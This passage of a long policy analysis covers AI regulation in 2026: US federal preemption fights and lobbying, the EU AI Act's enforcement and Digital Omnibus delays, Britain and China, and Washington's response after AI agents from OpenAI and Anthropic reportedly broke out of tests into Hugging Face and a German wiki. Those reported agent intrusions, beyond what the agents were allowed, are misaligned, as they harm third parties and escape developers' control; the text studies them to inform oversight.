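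The laws on frontier models are also a poor example of the problem. They apply to a handful of very large companies and use nearly the same definitions. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours has also met California's 15-day limit. Different rules are a burden mainly when obeying one means breaking another. Schruers gave a real example, in which some states require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. That problem affects online services in general.

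The best reply is that the 2025 moratorium would have removed state laws for ten years with no federal standard in their place. A three-year ban is shorter, but Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI," and that is at least five times as long as the time lag between closed and open-weight models.

EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would give states less reason to add their own. SB 53 already lets a company meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that state officials have accepted as at least equally strict, and the law does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also bars California cities and counties from making their own rules on the subject, so its supporters evidently saw some value in uniformity.

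A federal minimum standard would not fully satisfy the industry, because states could still add different, stricter rules, and someone would have to decide which laws count as stricter. But an industry that mainly wanted consistency could offer to accept strict federal rules in exchange for barring states from going further. Demanding limits on the states before accepting such rules suggests that the industry also wants fewer rules.

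### Why a few companies can outweigh millions of people

Most Republican voters, and probably most other Americans, want the government to test AI models. Mancur Olson, an American economist, explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a majority like this often loses. People who share an interest do not automatically act on it. Each compares the cost $c$ of taking part with what they would gain, which is the value $v$ of winning multiplied by the change $\Delta p$ that their own effort makes to the chance of winning. They take part if

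$$v \, \Delta p > c.$$

Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $100 million a year each and would be worth $10 a year to each of 260 million adults. Its benefits would total $2.6 billion a year and its costs $500 million, so it would be worth adopting. If a company spends $1 million on lobbying and lowers the rule's chances by two percentage points, it can expect to save $2 million in the first year. If a citizen spends an hour writing to a senator and raises the rule's chances by one in a million, the citizen gains a thousandth of a cent a year on average. The citizen would get the same $10 if other people wrote instead. Olson called people who benefit without contributing free riders, and a large group has many more of them than a small one.

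Olson's argument fits the history of SB 1047 fairly well, but it seems to predict that the industry would also have won on preemption. One reason the industry did not win is that state legislators are a small group with a lot to lose, namely their own power to make laws, and they organised as Olson would expect. AI companies also disagreed with one another about which rules they could accept.

A few donors who care strongly can also pay for an advocacy group that speaks for millions of people who would never join it. In June 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

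Preemption would also let companies focus their lobbying on Congress. The industry now has to fight state bills one at a time, and it sometimes loses. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it.

### What the money shows

Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. The company also spent at least $90,000 over a year promoting policies in California that favour data centres.

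Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Much of the money for both camps comes from people and companies that profit from AI.

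Figures like these show what companies care about and when they began to care, but not whether money changed a decision. Donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them, and a company may spend more because the government is threatening it. Anthropic's lobbying grew during the months when the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk and the Commerce Department banned its models, so the increase may have been a response to those actions.

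The spending totals also miss some of the most effective kinds of influence. David Sacks's phone call to Trump on 21 May and the White House letter to Utah cost nothing. A rich committee can frighten a legislator without spending a dollar in their district, and a governor mindful of the AI companies in his state may know what they want without a lobbyist telling him. Drafts of a law from before and after its sponsors met the companies would be better evidence. In New York, the fines fell by exactly 90% between two versions, but spending figures cannot show who asked for that.

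### Capture, and Anthropic's own bill

George Stigler, another economist, argued that industries often seek regulation because they can shape it to their advantage. Bruce Yandle added that these industries do best with allies who have nobler motives. His example was American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked having no legal competition one day a week.

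The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI. In its account, the Baptists are safety advocates, who may be sincere, and the bootleggers are the leading developers, which can afford compliance costs that would cripple smaller rivals. Legislators depend on these developers for expertise, which makes it easier for the companies to shape the details of the rules. R Street would prefer to leave the rules to private bodies such as insurers.

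The state laws don't fit this account well. Their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the laws spare small competitors and burden the companies that are supposed to benefit. If companies have captured these laws, they have done so by making them weak. Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik makes this charge in *Of course the government should regulate AI*, arguing that AI executives welcome regulation as long as they have designed it. The record partly supports him, since OpenAI opposed the bill that could have stopped a model's release and endorsed a law without that power.

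According to Mother Jones's summary of Politico's account, Anthropic's draft bill could preempt stricter state laws, but it would also let the government block a model's release or use. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model's development or internal use.

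The $1 billion and 50-person thresholds in Anthropic's bill match SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and the Obernolte and Trahan draft used them too. But SB 53 uses them to determine what a company has to plan for and report, whereas Anthropic's bill uses them to limit what the government may stop. The word "imminent" makes the bill's standard even harder to meet. Nothing publicly known about the Hugging Face intrusion or Fable 5 would have met it. If the bill counts the damage from each incident separately, as SB 53 does, a model that enabled a hundred attacks costing $50 million each would also stay below the threshold, despite $5 billion in total damage.

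Anthropic defends its position by saying the bill sets out "sensible policies" that it has publicly advocated since June. Other arguments also support it. No state law lets officials block a release, so even a narrow power to do so would be a stronger restraint than any in those laws. The export-control letter of June also showed why a company might want a high and clearly defined bar. A company that wanted no restraint could have opposed every bill.

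The company still has an interest in a law that would probably have prevented its own ban. The preemption clause is harder to defend than the threshold, because it would leave states less free to address smaller harms that a federal power reserved for catastrophes wouldn't cover. Congress could keep the blocking power and drop the preemption clause.

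## The European Union's AI Act, with Britain and China for comparison

Since 2024, the European Union has had a law that lets officials take a frontier AI model off the market, which no American law on AI does. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce it against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand documents, examine a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

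The 3% limit exceeds the fixed €15 million limit for any company with more than €500 million in annual turnover. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, while the maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. If European officials hesitate even with these powers, American politics can't fully explain why governments are reluctant to restrain AI companies.

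### What the Act and its Code ask of developers

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The Act states its testing and reporting duties only briefly, and the Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 turns them into procedures.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety chapter as a cycle. The developer lists the systemic risks its model could pose, estimates how likely and severe each one is, and decides whether that level is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment until every risk is acceptable. The list must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

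A developer therefore can't leave loss of control out of its assessment because its staff find it far-fetched. But the developer is the first to judge what is acceptable, and a company that misunderstands its own test environment, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, may pass its own assessment. Outside testing is meant to correct this. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that developers of very capable models must have external experts test them and must monitor them once they are on the market.

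Signing the Code is voluntary. Tech Policy Press lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI among the signatories. Elon Musk's company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has to obey the Act and find its own way of showing that it does. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, notes that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies.

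### Five years and three months

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021 and gained its powers over model developers 1,929 days later.

| Date | Step | Days since previous step | OpenAI's leading public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | – | GPT-3 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 1,198 | GPT-4o |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | 366 | o3, with GPT-5 five days away |
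| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine developers | 365 | GPT-5.6 Sol |

GPT-3 could write a passable paragraph, while GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models behind the attack on Hugging Face. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing used to train GPT-5 is about 200 times the figure for GPT-3. In April 2021 Anthropic was a few months old and had no product. By August 2026 it was selling its fifth generation of models.

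Some of this delay had causes other than reluctance. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for, and a general-purpose model has no single use. Legislators wrote most of the rules for such models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, 44 months before enforcement began. They made the last two years a transition period so that companies could prepare and the Commission could hire staff.

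The transition period was still long for this technology. Open-weight models are only three to seven months behind closed ones, so an ability that is new when a law like this enters into force can be downloaded well over a year before anyone can enforce the law.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The European Parliament and the member governments reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Act's strictest rules on the use of AI were due to begin.

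Those rules cover what the Act calls high-risk systems. Some are standalone systems that help make decisions about people, for instance in hiring or lending. Others are safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts.

| Rule | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk systems in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
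| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | None |
| The Commission's powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | None |

The law firm Steptoe confirms that the Omnibus neither suspends nor defers the duties on general-purpose models. So the best-known European delay affected frontier developers only if they also sold high-risk systems.

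The Union passed the amendment in 250 days, compared with 1,198 for the Act. An amendment is much shorter than a whole law, but the difference also suggests that the institutions can work faster when a deadline approaches.

Besides changing dates, the Omnibus relaxed the rules for most businesses, though it tightened some. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure it. The Commission lost the power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act. But the Omnibus also bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and it gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority over more of the systems built on general-purpose models.

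### Why the Union delayed

The regulation's preamble says the dates were changed because the technical standards and the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules were both late. A harmonised standard translates a legal duty into steps that an engineer can follow, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply. Without standards, each company would have had to guess how to comply. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, from Denmark's standards body, Danish Standards, also says that the delay was meant to give companies the standards before the rules applied.

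This explanation fits the pattern of which rules were delayed. The high-risk rules depended on standards that were missing, while developers of general-purpose models had had their Code since July 2025. However, the regulation sets fixed dates that don't depend on when the standards are published, so companies keep the extra time even if the standards arrive early. Fixed dates make planning easier, and that may be enough to justify them.

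**Investment.** The preamble also mentions a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and a wish to improve competitiveness, and a European Commission page says the aim is to keep the rules "innovation-friendly". These documents are good evidence that officials worried about the costs to European business, but much weaker evidence that they feared losing particular investments. That doesn't rule out structural power, the influence companies have because governments depend on their investment, since it leaves few documents.

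**Company pressure.** In July 2025 more than 45 companies, including the aircraft maker Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to postpone the Act by two years. A spokesperson replied, "There is no grace period. There is no pause", according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025). Less than five months later the Commission proposed the Omnibus.

The letter singled out the rules for powerful models and the late Code, but those rules began on schedule a month later. The companies got most of the delay they wanted on high-risk systems and none on general-purpose models. They had also complained that the guidelines were unclear, which is the same problem as the missing standards. So although the timing looks suspicious, it is hard to tell whether officials gave in to pressure or agreed with the complaint.

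Pressure from the US government is the weakest explanation for the Omnibus. Donald Trump has accused the Union of using its technology laws to target American companies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. But the rules that fall most heavily on American developers were not delayed, and no public document appears to link the delay of other rules to Washington.

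The evidence therefore suggests that standards were the immediate cause of the delay, and that worries about competitiveness made it welcome. Lobbying probably contributed, but officials had a good reason to delay without it.

### Regulatory competition and the Brussels effect

Two theories make opposite predictions about how governments regulate companies that operate across borders. Under regulatory competition, one state softens its rules to attract firms that could go elsewhere, and others follow. Under the Brussels effect, a term the law professor Anu Bradford coined in 2012, a large market's rules spread abroad because firms that want to sell there find it easiest to follow the same rules everywhere.

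Suppose a company earns a profit $\pi$ from customers in the Union. Following the Union's rules only there, with a separate version of the product, costs $c$, and following them worldwide costs $C$. The company then

$$\text{stays if } \pi \ge \min(c, C), \qquad \text{complies worldwide if } C \le c.$$

For a frontier model, $c$ is very large, since a developer would have to train or at least maintain a second model for Europeans. Testing for loss of control on behalf of one continent also makes little sense. The Brussels effect should therefore be strong for general-purpose models. For a hiring tool, most of the cost is paperwork for each customer, so $c$ may well be lower than $C$, and a company can follow the rules in Europe and ignore them elsewhere.

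Regulatory competition also affects the Act's rules on models and its high-risk rules differently. The Act applies to any developer that sells in the Union, wherever it is based, so a company can escape the rules on models only by giving up European customers or making them wait. The high-risk rules fall partly on European manufacturers, banks and employers, whose competitors abroad may not face the same costs. Several of these European companies signed the letter of July 2025.

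This predicts what happened fairly well. The Union kept its rules for frontier developers, nearly all of them foreign, and relaxed the rules that burdened its own industry. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) similarly argues that governments use AI rules to promote national interests, while companies act strategically and sometimes try to turn the rules to their own advantage. However, delays in the standards also explain this pattern, so the Omnibus cannot show which explanation is right.

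Some direct evidence supports the Brussels effect. The big American developers, apart from Meta, signed the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic also told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. But a company can adopt the Code's procedures without becoming much safer. OpenAI had signed it about a year before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its staff still lacked clear rules on who should stop a test. So far, Europe has mainly exported a duty to assess risks and report incidents.

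### The first enforcement

The AI Office started with a small staff. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit responsible had 36 people, and Fortune (2026) reported days later that the Commission was adding 38 to the office.

The Commission used its new powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked developers about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the Commission can fine a company for a false or misleading answer. This procedure is slower than the letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June, but a company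 knows what officials want and under which law.

The Commission took longer to ask about the break-ins themselves. Virkkunen convened its panel of scientific experts on 9 October. On 6 November, 108 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. It received their answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though the decision might slip to January. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

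Formal proceedings would thus begin about four and a half to six months after OpenAI's admission, and any fine would come later. That is slow compared with the agents, which needed three days at Hugging Face. The delay is not clear evidence of reluctance, since the Commission is building its first case under an untested law against two companies that can afford good lawyers. Failure to examine the models directly would be a better sign of reluctance. The Commission has had the power to do so since August and had not publicly used it by early December.

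According to ECO, Virkkunen told reporters that the companies did file incident reports but that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press. She said companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, which is consistent with Anthropic taking more than six months to find its first incident. Regulators can't rely on mandatory reporting to learn about incidents that companies haven't noticed.

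### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the break-ins at all, because the models were being tested. Three passages matter:

- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service.
- Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research and development.
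- Recital 97, part of the preamble, treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system of its own and puts that system into service.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, uses the recital to argue that the Act can apply to a model before its public release. In his view, a company that gives its staff a coding agent has put a system into service. He reads the exemption for scientific research narrowly, since most research at an AI company aims at better products. But he treats the question as open. The answer affects a good deal of AI use, because companies often have a model for months before they release it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for six months. California's SB 53 avoids the problem by explicitly covering internal use.

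On this reading, the answer depends on which model was involved. The exemption for testing best fits the early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic tested in January before releasing the model in February. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol worst, because customers could already use that model when its agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI never meant to release the experimental model that ran most of the other agents, so lawyers would have to argue about whether a hacking test counts as putting a model into service.

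A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the AI Act's rules during testing, but that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers reply that the Act covers only models already on the market.

The official's reading has the odd result that a developer would have no duty to seal its test environment until it had leaked. The threat of a fine could still encourage companies to take care beforehand, but only if they realised their environment might leak, and Anthropic believed its own was closed.

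A stronger argument rests on Article 55, which, as KultureGeek points out, requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks linked to developing them. OpenAI and Anthropic both had such models on the market throughout the period. The Commission could therefore accept that the tests were exempt and still ask whether the companies had assessed the danger of running them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

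OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face three weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine developers, and the companies may also argue that it cannot punish earlier conduct. The case with the clearest effect inside the Union is the takeover of a German programming wiki by OpenAI's agents. The Commission has received an incident report on the takeover, according to AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*.

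### Britain: access without a law

Britain's Labour government took office in July 2024 and said that month it would seek to pass a law regulating the developers of the most powerful models. It had not introduced such a bill by the end of 2025. Ministers reportedly wanted to stay in step with the Trump administration and worried about putting off AI companies. No such law appears to be in force as of December 2026.

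Britain relies instead on the expertise of AISI, its testing institute, and on developers' willingness to let it examine their models. For a time this gave better access than the European law. By May 2026 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access, while AISI had tested the model directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Anthropic had also declined to meet members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The Commission said the powers it would gain in August would secure access if it needed it.

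AISI can tell a company what it found but cannot block a release, and a company that dislikes its conclusions can stop sharing models. That may give ministers another reason not to legislate, because a law that annoyed developers could lead them to withdraw that access. No public document shows that this influenced the decision. Still, dependence on the companies explains Britain's reluctance better than the Union's, since the Union had little frontier industry to lose.

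### China: quick rules with a different purpose

China regulated chatbots far faster than Europe did. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August. Companies whose public services could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In practice, officials can keep a chatbot from the public. This is a stronger restraint than anything in the AI Act, which requires no approval before release.

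Some governments can impose binding rules on AI companies quickly. A state without elections, independent courts or a free press can skip most of the steps that took Europe five years, and its companies have fewer ways to resist.

China's rules mainly protect the state's control over information. They require companies to block content that threatens the government or departs from official values. They exempt research and services that are not offered to the public in mainland China, much as the AI Act exempts testing. An official technical committee has published a safety framework that lists loss of control as a risk, but it is voluntary.

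China's rules also cover services but not model weights, so Z.ai could publish GLM-5.2 even though the model readily attempts dangerous tasks. The government can keep chatbots from discussing forbidden politics, but it evidently did not make refusing dangerous tasks a condition of publication.

Even on content, Beijing made concessions to industry. The draft required everything a model generated to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. The final version calls for companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy and adds language about encouraging innovation.

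China therefore seems to share other governments' reluctance to restrain AI companies, but to have a different bargain with them. Companies accept strict control over what their services tell the Chinese public, and the state largely leaves them free to build and export more capable models. Chinese officials have been about as hesitant as American ones to adopt restraints that would slow the technology itself. But their control over chatbots suggests that they could enforce limits on frontier models if they wanted to, which matters for any agreement to slow the AI race.

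## Washington's response to the intrusions, July to December 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and nine days later Anthropic disclosed its own incidents. If a shock is enough to end a government's reluctance to restrain AI companies, one would expect Washington to have imposed binding restraints soon afterwards.

| Date (2026) | Days after OpenAI's admission | What happened | Binding on companies? |
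|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | 2 | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Only if it passes |
| 28 July | 7 | Employees of AI companies publish an open letter | No |
| 4 August | 14 | The White House briefs companies on model reviews | No |
| 29 September | 70 | Six companies sign an accord with President Trump | No |
| Mid-October | About 85 | The Federal Trade Commission confirms subpoenas | Yes, to hand over documents |
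| 3 November | 105 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | No |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, wrote the first bill. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

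The bill might not have covered the intrusion that prompted it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. Most of OpenAI's agents ran on a model the company never meant to release, and they were taking a test.

The reporting deadline is also long compared with the attack. If the 15 days had started on 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff recognised what the agents were doing, the report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the attack. OpenAI could already stop the runs, but its staff advised that this was unnecessary. The more useful part of the bill therefore lets someone outside the company decide whether to stop them, provided that officials hear about the problem in time.

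Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes the bill. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he doubts that officials could use it to stop an intrusion quickly. He also expects companies to settle for a legal minimum as "a sort of false baseline of safety" instead of competing to be safer. Any minimum standard can have that effect, but OpenAI had no clear rule in June about who should stop a test, so even a low baseline might have helped.

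By 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the newly elected members took their seats in January.

### Employees ask for a way to slow down

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,171 signatures within days and more than 1,300 by August, according to The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

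They worried most that AI could soon speed up AI research, until systems improved faster than people could understand or control them. They wrote that each company and country is under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Sacks and others describe the same prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, but here the competitors themselves were asking for a way out.

Companies that want to slow down together also face American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A government could require all the companies to slow down, or exempt an agreement between them from antitrust law.

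CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported that OpenAI replied to the letter by saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". In late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, which was the closest thing to an international result. A few days later, Trump played down cooperation, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

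### Private talks and a proposed regulator

On 4 August the White House met more than a dozen companies to discuss its framework for voluntary reviews of new models, which it has not published. Trump's June order had already set 1 August as the deadline, so the meeting was not really a response to the intrusions. The companies had not seen the details beforehand, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that Chris McGuire, the former White House official, called the secrecy "baffling".

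Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the meeting to ask how it evaluates models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. According to the Chinese news report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), the companies disagreed about what they wanted. OpenAI wanted a national standard that replaces state laws. Anthropic wanted compulsory tests and opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was as strong. Google proposed an independent body, backed by the industry and supervised by the government, to verify voluntary safety audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia defended open-weight models.

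Google's idea resembled one that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of its AI laboratory DeepMind, had proposed in July. Constantin (2026) described it in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Hassabis wanted a US-led standards body that would examine frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

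Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a similar plan, partly because companies had complained about improvised reviews, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. Officials presented it to Trump in mid-August. Trump then called Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who objected to the plan.

Accounts differ on how firmly Mark Zuckerberg objected to the proposed AI watchdog. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog*, which relays a report by Politico, cites a senior official who said that Zuckerberg opposed the idea. Another person briefed on the call said that he asked only for regulators who shared Trump's light-touch views. The Wall Street Journal reported that Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also lobbied Trump against the body, and that Trump then did not go ahead. The details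 deserve some caution because they come from a summary quoted in *Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang convinced Trump to block AI regulatory agency*, on the gossip site Celebitchy. The three men reportedly feared that the body would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### What the September accord commits companies to

Six weeks after the call, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. It describes four layers of control for each company:

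1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from entering computer systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
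4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord states that it may make sense "over time" to turn the four steps into law.

The internal team, the auditor and the board committee do the checking. The accord leaves open who chooses the auditor and what standards apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). Companies do not have to publish the results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. The accord sets no penalty for a breach and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance (National Law Review, *Trump's AI Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

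The wording is weak too. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, a statement nobody can ever show to be false. The official finds the firmer "will" only in the promise to hold meetings. That slightly understates the commitment, because the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also says the companies "are committed to doing this".

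OpenAI had parts of the first two layers in June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert and staff examined it. The third layer might have helped more, because a competent auditor could have noticed that nobody had a clear duty to stop a test. But the accord would have let the company ignore the auditor.

Trump said a committee of about ten people would oversee the arrangement. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by four senior officials, to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (by about 1 February 2027).

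### Can the companies police themselves?

Zuckerberg argues that companies have a "strong natural incentive" to make AI safe, because people will not use agents that ignore their wishes. This is true of faults that users notice, but the July attack harmed Hugging Face and the moderator of a German wiki, not OpenAI's customers. Customers may also prefer a riskier model, as Anthropic's employees did with Mythos 5.

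Zuckerberg also wrote in August that slowing a model's release "even by a month" would endanger America's lead over China. This is in tension with the accord he signed, since an auditor who finds a serious fault is of little use unless the company delays the model to fix it.

A better argument for self-regulation is that the companies understand their systems better than officials do. Detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months may soon be obsolete, whereas an auditor can adapt. Companies also sometimes restrain themselves. The day before the signing, OpenAI held back a model called Astra 6.1 because it had failed to meet the company's safety standards, according to *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The next day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins (Basu,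 *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2021 to 2025, argues that self-regulation often serves to keep governments from stepping in. Her example is Meta, which began its own oversight projects around 2018. She says jury trials later revealed that the company had concealed evidence that its products seriously harmed children and teenagers. In her view, laws on negligence, defective products and unfair business practices already apply to AI companies. She wants Congress to also require testing and independent supervision, and to consider breaking up the largest companies.

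Khan is less fair to Amodei. She describes him as proposing that companies police themselves, but he wanted an antitrust exemption and has also called for binding regulation. Her warning about Meta applies best to the accord, which puts the companies in charge of nearly everything.

The comparison with finance also shows how little the accord demands. Self-regulation by FINRA depends heavily on the law.

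| | FINRA | The September accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nearly every broker that deals with the public, by law | Six companies, by choice |
| Who sets the standards | FINRA, usually with the SEC's approval | The companies, at their meetings |
| Who checks | FINRA's examiners | The company's own team and an outside auditor |
| What follows a breach | A fine, suspension or expulsion | No penalty |

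FINRA is limited as a model for Hassabis's proposal. The new body's main job would be to vet products before firms sell them, which FINRA does little of. FINRA also has about 3,000 member firms, so no single firm dominates it, while a frontier AI regulator might have six. Musk described the accord's arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than companies grading only their own. It probably is, but competitors may also go easy on one another.

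FINRA's best-known failure was missing Bernard Madoff's fraud. Its examiners visited his brokerage firm repeatedly, but he ran the fraud through an advisory business that FINRA did not supervise. A body that examined AI models only before release would have a similar gap in its oversight, because all the July break-ins happened during internal tests.

### The subpoenas

In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported. The agency, which enforces consumer protection law, wanted records about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies.

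This was the most forceful federal response to the incidents, and it needed no new law, which supports Khan's point. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Deception is probably the easier case to make, because the agency has often pursued companies that broke public promises about privacy. It might bring the same charge against a company that signed the accord and then never hired an auditor, which could give a voluntary promise some legal force.

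The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Instead, it obtains an order and can fine the company if it breaks that order. An investigation examines what a company has already done, so it can deter future careless tests but cannot stop one in progress. The FTC appears to have brought no charges by early December. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, whose stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI.

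### Quiet politics and loud politics

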